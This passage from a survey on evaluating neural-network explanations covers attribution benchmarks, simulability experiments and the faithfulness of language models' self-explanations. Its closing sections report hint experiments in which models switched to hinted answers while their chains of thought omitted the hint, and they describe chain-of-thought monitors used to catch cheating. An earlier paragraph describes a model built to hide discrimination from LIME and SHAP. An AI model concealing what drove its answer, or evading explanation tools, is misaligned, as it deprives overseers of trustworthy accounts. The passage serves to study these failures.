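If an attribution map stays the same when every weight in the network is randomized, it carries no information about what the network learned. If the map changes, it may be informative or merely noisy. Comparison with a random network is also a useful control for other kinds of explanation.

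### Removing features and retraining

A more direct test removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far accuracy falls. But the network was not trained on images with missing pieces, and this can also lower its accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard image network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the same kind of network from scratch on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore happened because the damaged images were unlike the training images, not because information was lost.

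Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), builds on this. They used each attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image by importance. They then replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour and trained five new networks for each percentage. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than when randomly chosen pixels are replaced. They compared 18 methods on three collections of photographs (ImageNet, birds and food), which required 540 modified datasets.

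The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of the image, did worse than a single map. Two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other takes their variance across the copies.

Hooker and colleagues also tested the benchmark on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that deliberately put the useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made a worthless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

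Retraining, however, tests a different network from the one that produced the scores. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every training example. A network trained without x1 can use twice x2 instead and lose no accuracy, even though A relies on both inputs. ROAR therefore measures whether the removed pixels hold information that the remaining pixels lack, which is only indirect evidence about what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that features can be redundant. They remove features in several steps so that a sudden late drop in accuracy can reveal the redundancy.

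The benchmark also seems to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. With integrated gradients, Deep SHAP or Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better, but another method did about as well once its maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. This is probably because removing pixels according to a blurry map takes out whole patches, whereas a network can fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours.

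Occlusion, LIME and most versions of Shapley values share a weakness because they test the model on unfamiliar inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe how an attacker can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real records but not on the odd-looking ones that LIME and Kernel SHAP generate, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. One remedy is to fill the removed parts of an input with realistic content from a generative model, though someone then has to validate that model. Another is to train the network on masked inputs from the start.

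### The impossibility theorem

Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods cannot reliably answer such questions. The theorem has four conditions:

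- The method is complete, so the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. Here this means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

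Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear, so the theorem applies to them. Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to decide between two possible behaviours, such as the output rising or falling as the feature increases. The rule has a success rate for each behaviour, measured on the model where it does worst. By the theorem, these two rates cannot add up to more than 1, which is the total that tossing a coin achieves.

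The idea of the proof is visible with a single feature. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, and take two networks:

C = ReLU(x)

D = 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

Networks C and D both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the single feature's score to equal the difference between these outputs, so every complete method gives it a score of 1 in both networks. But if x rises to 1.1, the output of C rises to 1.1 and the output of D falls to 3.3 − 2.4 = 0.9. The score alone is therefore not enough to predict whether increasing x will raise or lower the output.

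The same construction works in general. Given any model, we can build another that behaves identically near the input but differs elsewhere, so that its output changes by any chosen amount between the baseline and the input. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because completeness fixes a feature's score in a model that depends only on that feature. Conversely, models that behave identically near the input can have different scores. For example, the network 0.5 + ReLU(x − 0.5) has the same output as C whenever x is at least 0.5, but its score is 0.5 instead of 1.

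The scores are still correct, since the output of D is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline. But it is a mistake to read that difference as a prediction of what a further change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues give a published example of this mistake from medicine, where researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival measure.

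The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks could be much tamer than D, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They moved features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. These results suggest that the problem also affects ordinary trained networks, although those in the study were small.

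The theorem limits what people can infer from attribution scores, and the same limit would apply to two methods that always agreed with each other. Sarpong and Commey take the theorem to mean that disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable, but it does not show that.

The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, all the standard methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, because it does not depend on a distant baseline. Anyone who can run the model can also change the feature and look at the output. For example, running network D once at x = 1.1 answers a question that cannot be answered from any complete attribution.

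Bilodeau and colleagues also work out how many runs a guarantee requires. Suppose the output can change by at most L times the change in a feature, and the user wants to detect any response of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm, and detects a real response with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance for one feature. If ten features can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so direct queries suit questions about only a few features.

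### Measures of faithfulness

There are now many numerical measures of how faithful an attribution is to the network. In the table, s(x) is the network's score for the class it predicts.

| Measure | Calculation | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Change the input by random amounts, use the attribution to predict each change in s, and average the squared errors | Low |
| Sufficiency | s(x) minus the score when only the highlighted features remain | Low |
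| Comprehensiveness | s(x) minus the score when the highlighted features are gone | High |
| Perturbation response, important features | Average size of the change in s when noise disturbs the top-ranked features | High |
| Perturbation response, unimportant features | The same, when noise disturbs all the other features | Low |

Infidelity is the average of (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², where φᵢ is the score for feature i and I is the random change. All of these measures require running the network on altered inputs, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs applies to them too.

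Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict even in network A. Suppose an explanation highlights only x1 at (1, 1). Keeping x1 and setting x2 to 0 leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible result. Removing x1 also leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is also 0, which means the explanation highlights nothing the output depends on.

The ranking of attributions by infidelity can even reverse when the random changes are different. At (1, 1), the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, and the occlusion scores are 0 and 0. If each change removes one input, the output stays the same, and the infidelity is 0 for occlusion and 1/4 for Shapley values. If each change removes both inputs, the output falls by 1, and the infidelity is 1 for occlusion and 0 for Shapley values.

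*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a case in which three measures each rate a different explanation of the same output best. The model's score is 20 when all four of its features are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two features with the highest attributions count as highlighted.

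| Attribution | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 (best) | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 (best) | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 (best) |

The top row matches the effect of removing each feature exactly, yet its two highlighted features produce a score of only 1 without the others. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. People agree that a faithful explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a reader may take a list of scores as a forecast of how the output will change, as a list of features the output depends on, or as a list of features that are enough to produce it. One of these claims can be true while another is false, so anyone who reports a faithfulness result should say which claim they tested and why it suits the explanation's intended use.

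### Attributions to internal features

When the features are parts of the network itself, researchers can change one directly and observe the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 32,768 features for the model's seventh layer.

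They trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. It was right 76% of the time. They then used SHAP to divide the probe's output among the features, averaging over 2,000 sentences. For the causal test, they raised the activation of one feature at a time and measured how far this shifted the language model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. They tested the 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences.

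| Score given to each feature | Rank correlation with size of effect | Rank correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP gave a modest indication of which features had large effects, but its correlation with direction (whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful") was not statistically significant. The probe's weights gave a modest indication of direction instead, with no statistically significant correlation with size. When the probe was a small neural network, SHAP again had some success with size (0.279) and none with direction.

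Averaging may partly explain why the average SHAP values failed to match the direction of effects. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation. This value is positive in some sentences and negative in others, so over many sentences the values largely cancel, and the sign of their average can be due to chance. Consistent with this, SHAP values for individual sentences matched the direction of effects better than the averages did, though the correlation was only about 0.14 among active features.

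The test also used SHAP to explain the probe but interventions to measure the language model. SHAP values for a linear probe are exact, so the poor correlations mainly show that the probe and the model use the features differently. The SHAP values would still mislead anyone who took them as an account of the model.

Xie and Al-Moubayed found two further problems. With the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but none agreed well with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right. The methods also handled additions better than deletions. When the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the changed features with an accuracy of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotive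 word in a sentence, accuracy was 0.520.

### Scores with a stated question

Defenders of attribution can accept most of these results and reply that a score is still useful once the researcher states the choices behind it. For Sarpong and Commey, dependence on the baseline counts as a failure only if the researcher leaves the baseline out or presents the result as the only possible one. They propose that every study using attributions should report ten things:

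1. The model and the exact output to be explained
2. What counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display
3. The baseline
4. What it means for a feature to be absent
5. The path or sampling method
6. Which axioms the method satisfies
7. The number of samples or steps, and the remaining error
8. The result of a randomisation check
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
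10. The known weaknesses that apply in this setting

In one illustration, a report on a credit model lists 14 features and a baseline of 1,000 training records. It warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated, which affects how the method divides the attribution between them.

The checklist would make results easier to reproduce and compare, but it cannot ensure that a score answers the user's question. A complete report on network D could include the baseline, the path and an integration error of zero, and a reader could still wrongly conclude that raising x would raise the output. The checklist would be stronger if it also required stating the decision the score is meant to inform. Bilodeau and colleagues, writing as critics, similarly recommend defining the task first and then choosing or building a method for it.

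Notices of credit refusal show how a stated purpose can guide the choices made in computing an attribution. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed computing Shapley values relative to an approved applicant and naming the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the baseline should be an applicant who only just qualified, because the notice is meant to show people where they fell short.

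Knowing an attribution's purpose does not settle which features it should name. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the estimated risk by 4 points, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points to each factor in the combination, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the two omitted factors would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either of the reasons named. If the record of credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

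## Simulability: whether a person can work out what the model will do

A person can work out a network's output by doing the calculation by hand, or by predicting the result from a rule of thumb or from experience of how the network behaves. Someone who calculates an output correctly may still have no idea what would change it, while a regular user of a chatbot may often guess its reply without knowing any of its weights.

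Networks A and B are easy in both senses. At (0.3, 0.4), the hidden neuron in A receives 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the output is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. In B, the two neurons output 0.7 and 0, which also gives 0.7. Prediction is even quicker, because A's output is always the sum of its inputs, capped at 1. B follows the same rule, except that a negative sum gives 0.

For each token, a language model performs roughly one multiplication for every parameter it uses. If it uses 3 billion parameters, a person doing one multiplication a second without a break would need about 95 years for a single token. Lipton allowed estimates of a "reasonable" time to differ by several orders of magnitude, but someone a thousand times faster would still need about five weeks per token. In practice, people can only simulate a model of this size by predicting its output rather than calculating it.

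### The size of a model and the length of one calculation

Lipton's distinction between reading a whole model and following one prediction matters most for decision trees. A tree with 20 yes-or-no tests on every path has over a million endpoints, yet following one prediction takes only 20 tests. Paths in the same tree can also differ in length. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one input takes 17 elementary operations and another takes 32.

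A person simulating a linear model can't skip any non-zero weight, since every prediction uses all of them. A long rule list can take nearly as much work, because the rules apply in order and a person must check 899 rules before reaching a case's only match at rule 900. Lipton's point that a compact network can be easier to follow than a large linear model therefore also applies to long rule lists and deep trees.

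Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured both versions of simulability without human readers. They rewrote small models as plain sequences of arithmetic and comparisons, then used running time as a proxy for the length of one calculation and file size as a proxy for the length of the whole model. Trees ran faster than small neural networks, but networks could have smaller files than trees with a similar number of parameters.

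### Simpler models and distillation

A model is easier to simulate if it is *sparse*, meaning that most of its weights are zero. The lasso, a method for fitting linear models, adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the absolute size of the weights, so a weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the error by enough to outweigh the penalty. Limiting a decision tree's depth caps the number of questions that lead to a prediction. However, in a comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, Billa and colleagues found that models designed to be sparse took significantly longer to train.

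If a network already works well, developers can instead train a small model to imitate it, which is called *distillation*. Kohler and colleagues did this with networks that control simulated vehicles and robots or play Atari games:

1. Run the network, and record the situations it meets and the action it takes in each.
2. Fit the small model, or student, to these records.
3. Let the student act, and record what the network would have done in the situations the student gets into.
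4. Refit the student to all the records, and repeat.

Students that learned only from the network's own runs did worse on the control and robot tasks, probably because their mistakes took them into situations the network had never met.

In one task, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. A linear model for this task computes three sums from the car's position p and velocity v, and takes the action with the largest:

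push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car moving right at v = 0.02 gives sums of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the model pushes right. At v = −0.02 the sums are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. A person can do these six multiplications by hand, or skip them and predict that the model will usually push in the direction the car is already moving.

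The students almost always matched the networks on simple control tasks like this one, but on average they did worse than them on the robots and Atari games. Some solved Pong, where 20 numbers describe the state of play, but none solved Seaquest, which needs 180.

If a student replaces the network, users may lose some performance, but they can follow the exact model that makes the decisions. If the network stays in use and the student only explains it, the student is an approximation that may fail without warning. For example, network A could pass for a distilled version of B because a test on non-negative inputs would find no errors.

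### Experiments with calculation by hand

Slack and colleagues tested whether people can run small models themselves. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had made a full effort. Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) and a tiny neural network, with worksheets that required only arithmetic. The inputs had no real-world meaning, so background knowledge could not help.

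After each calculation, the researchers changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier working but had no blank worksheet. All answers were yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input, by hand | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Slightly changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
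| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

For the neural network, 60% was better than chance, but 54% was not significantly better. People who had just worked through the network still could not reliably tell what a small change would do. If everyone who failed to work out the answer guessed, a 60% success rate would mean that only about one person in five worked it out. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on the network.

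The time people took rose with the number of operations, but the kind of operation matters too. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 2,672 answers to multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Half the questions tested simulability. One asked for the approximate value of (5x1 + 1)/cos(x2 − 3.14) at x1 = 8 and x2 = 6.28, which is −41. The other half asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it stays within bounds. The researchers combined correctness and confidence into a percentage score, and fitted

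score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4m − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the total number of variables, constants and operations, n is the number of operations, and m is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as cosines and square roots. c is the number of times one of these is applied directly to the result of another. Adding a variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, whereas taking the cosine of a square root already in the formula lowers it by 8.6. The estimate is rough, with an average error of 26%, but it suggests why deep networks are hard to follow, since they apply one non-linear function after another. However, the survey did not include the ReLU, which is much easier to compute than a cosine.

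### Predicting a model of apartment prices

A model that people can predict might also be one they use well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four randomized experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between these groups came from how the researchers presented the model. The two-feature version was

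price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, people with a model saw 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. Seeing the weights did not help with the eight-feature model. In an unplanned analysis, the group that saw all eight weights guessed worse than the other three groups, including those that saw no weights.

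Being able to predict the model did not lead people to rely on it more. On ordinary apartments, the group with two visible weights followed the model's predictions no more closely than the group with eight hidden weights, although the first group reported slightly more confidence in the model. Participants with a model did better than those without one, but on average they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

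The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high because the formula doesn't account for how unusual it is for a one-bedroom apartment to have three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. People with a model estimated this apartment's price less accurately than people without one, and among those with a model, people who saw the weights did worse than people who didn't.

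A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave much the same results, so New York's high prices were not the cause. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved half the distance. Again, how far people moved did not differ significantly between two visible weights and eight hidden ones. This time, visible weights did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

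The researchers suspected that the table of weights overloaded people with information, so they might not notice that an apartment was strange. People who had already estimated its price would have had to look at it. In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people less likely to correct the model when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. These participants had not guessed the model's predictions first, so doing so could not have biased their own estimates.

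This is good evidence that simulability does not automatically help people catch errors, at least for members of the public using a simple linear model. Experts or people with more practice might do better.

### Whether explanations improve prediction

Most networks are too large for anyone to read their weights, so the practical question is whether a post-hoc explanation helps people predict what the network will do. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in two ways in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

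The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted how models would classify film reviews as positive or negative, and people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples, predicted the outputs for new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then predicted the same new cases again. Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations. In the counterfactual test, they made predictions with and without an explanation of the original output. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so participants could not succeed by giving the true answer.

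The five methods were LIME, Anchors, a prototype method, a decision-boundary method, and a combination of all four. Anchors gives a simple rule that almost guarantees the same output for similar inputs. The prototype method points to a similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that would flip the output. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Its first two columns pool the two tests, and its last two pool the two kinds of data.

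| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, those from LIME on income records and from the prototype method in the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce about one significant result. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the other methods may have helped too little for a study of this size to detect.

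Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. There was no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

In one case where the explanations failed, the model had classified a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive. Its output became negative after an edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and replaced two other words. The Anchors rule depended on the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 and had a constant of 0.91, which suggested that no small edit would change the output. Only 7 of 13 predictions of the new output were right.

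Memory is another obstacle, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), some people multiplied out the weights they had seen, while others remembered only which features counted for or against an answer. People who had studied a decision tree sometimes recalled the wrong feature or threshold.

More faithful explanations may make a model easier to predict. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 33 people predicted how image classifiers would identify birds. They were right 51.5% of the time with a classifier that scores each part of the bird using only that part of the image. With three other kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, they were right 33.3%, 38.4% and 46.5% of the time. The first classifier's scores also matched the effect of removing a part much more closely than those of rival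 part-based methods. But the only difference reported as significant was between 51.5% and 33.3%, and no group made predictions without explanations. The part-based explanations also came from different classifiers, some of which may be easier to predict regardless of the explanation.

Studies with people are hard to scale, so researchers now often have language models make the predictions instead, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes. Similar tests for single neurons involve predicting a neuron's activations from a description of what it responds to.

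### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A high score on any of these tests applies only to the kinds of input tested. Someone who has seen only non-negative inputs might conclude that a network's output is the sum of the inputs, up to a maximum of 1. They would predict 1,000 new non-negative cases perfectly, whether the network was A or B. At (−1, 0) their rule gives −1, which is right for A and wrong for B.

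Similarly, in the apartment study, people who could not see the model's weights guessed too low when asked what it would predict for the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. They apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, as they did themselves, and ordinary apartments had given them no reason to think otherwise. Anyone who worked through the formula would have reached $1,516,000.

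A person who calculates a model's output by hand will get the right answer for any input, provided they make no mistakes. For a large network, a person can feasibly only predict the output, and those predictions may be wrong for unusual inputs. A test of simulability therefore needs to include the unusual inputs that the network will receive in use.

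## Predicting a language model from its own explanations

No one can work through a large language model's calculations by hand, but unlike a decision tree or an image classifier, the model can write an explanation of its own answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a home office is tax-deductible can also ask why, and then use the explanation to predict how it would answer the same question about a garden shed. If such predictions are usually right, the explanations make the model more predictable.

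A language model can write its explanation before or after its answer. An explanation written afterwards cannot have affected the answer. A *chain of thought* is a series of steps that the model writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, modern reasoning models such as GPT-5 Thinking produce one explicitly. The answer may depend on these steps, because the model writes one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. For example, if the model writes "17 × 6 = 102", it can use the 102 in later steps.

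The model's answer may also not depend on its chain of thought. Its activations may already determine the answer before it writes the first step, or something the text never mentions may decide the answer. A chain of thought therefore needs to be tested for faithfulness, like any other explanation. It also has to be *legible*, meaning that a reader can understand it.

### Predicting the answers to related questions

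In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues adapted counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write themselves, and called the test counterfactual simulatability. The reader uses the explanation of one answer to infer how the model would answer related questions. For example, if a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, the reader should expect another "yes" to "Can penguins fly?". If the model answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though "no" is correct.

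The test produces two scores. *Precision* is the share of the reader's predictions that match the model's answers. *Generality* measures how varied the predictable questions are, and equals 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of them. Suppose the related questions ask whether penguins, sparrows and bats can fly. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so that question is not counted. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and "no" for penguins, precision is 1/2. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "can". The two remaining questions share one word ("fly") out of three ("fly", "penguins" and "sparrows"), so their similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3.

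A true explanation can also mislead. GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered "no".

Readers sometimes disagree about what an explanation implies. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans to show that a monkey would not outlive a person. Some readers thought they could infer from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others thought they couldn't, since it gave no lifespan for either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore asked readers whether the explanation logically implied an answer, and allowed them to fill gaps with common knowledge, so a model can lose points for lacking a fact. For example,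 if a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers will expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can. If the model has wrong information about what pigs eat, it might answer "no" without contradicting itself.

The experiments had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes/no questions that require several facts, and choose the better of two replies to an online post. Language models wrote the related questions. People made the predictions for the yes/no questions. GPT-4 made them for the other task, after a check showed that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

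| Precision | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, explanation afterwards | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Better of two replies | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues expected chains of thought to do better, because the answer comes after them and can depend on them, but found no clear difference. Precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation. The correlation was 0.012, whereas different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

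The test can detect a bad explanation. When the researchers made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But it is hard to tell how much the ordinary explanations helped, because no group of readers made predictions without them. The models answered 75.9% of the original yes/no questions correctly, so a reader who always predicted the correct answer to each question might also have done fairly well. The GPT-4 figures in the second row may also be too high, because GPT-4 was predicting itself.

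### Later tests with a comparison

More recent studies compare predictions made with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design, with both people and language models making the predictions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a language model to make the predictions and tells it that always predicting the correct answer will not work, because the model being predicted makes mistakes.

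The results so far are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two Qwen models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 397 billion. Five other language models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted how the Qwen models would respond to altered inputs. They did no better with the explanations than with the transcript alone. After the Qwen models were trained to explain their behaviour, their explanations helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones. The new explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the output, and these were often wrong. Strong predictors could probably do well from the transcript alone, so wrong explanations could hurt them more. Mayne and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit, and *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the difference may lie in the tasks.

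An explanation's content seems to matter more than its fluency. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared explanations that models wrote with attributions put into words. Among the attributions, those that pointed to the most important sentences most helped a language model predict the answers. Having another model rewrite the attributions in more fluent prose did not reliably help, and a fixed template worked substantially better.

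A model can also explain a decision by editing the input until it predicts that its decision would change. This kind of explanation is easy to check by running the model on the edited input. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models more often produced edits that did change their decisions. Prompting the models with a rationale led to smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people would choose, but these edits were less faithful.

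### Planted hints

Counterfactual simulatability shows how often an explanation misleads, but usually not what it left out. Hint experiments look for a particular omission:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

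If the chain of thought gives other reasons for the switch, a reader who believes it will wrongly expect the same answer when the hint is absent. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so a careful experiment has to allow for switches that happen by chance.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one condition, the hint was that the correct option was "(A)" in every worked example in the prompt. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

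Those models wrote out their steps because the prompt asked them to. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared on average in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and 39% of DeepSeek R1's. This was a clear improvement on the 2023 results, but most chains of thought still left out the hint.

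The closest measurements for a 2026 model are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September. A second model, the monitor, reads Astra's chain of thought and judges whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the answer. In other tests, the monitor identifies which steps Astra took or whether it cheated on a task. The score, which *Monitoring Monitorability* calls g-mean², is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. If a monitor catches 80% of the cases in which a hint mattered and correctly clears 90% of the others, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. The 25% and 39% from 2025 don't account for false alarms, so they can't be compared directly with these scores.

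Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most chain-of-thought lengths, although the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. In the "Health Queries: Patient Opinion" test, the gap remained even for long chains. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers cited the change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

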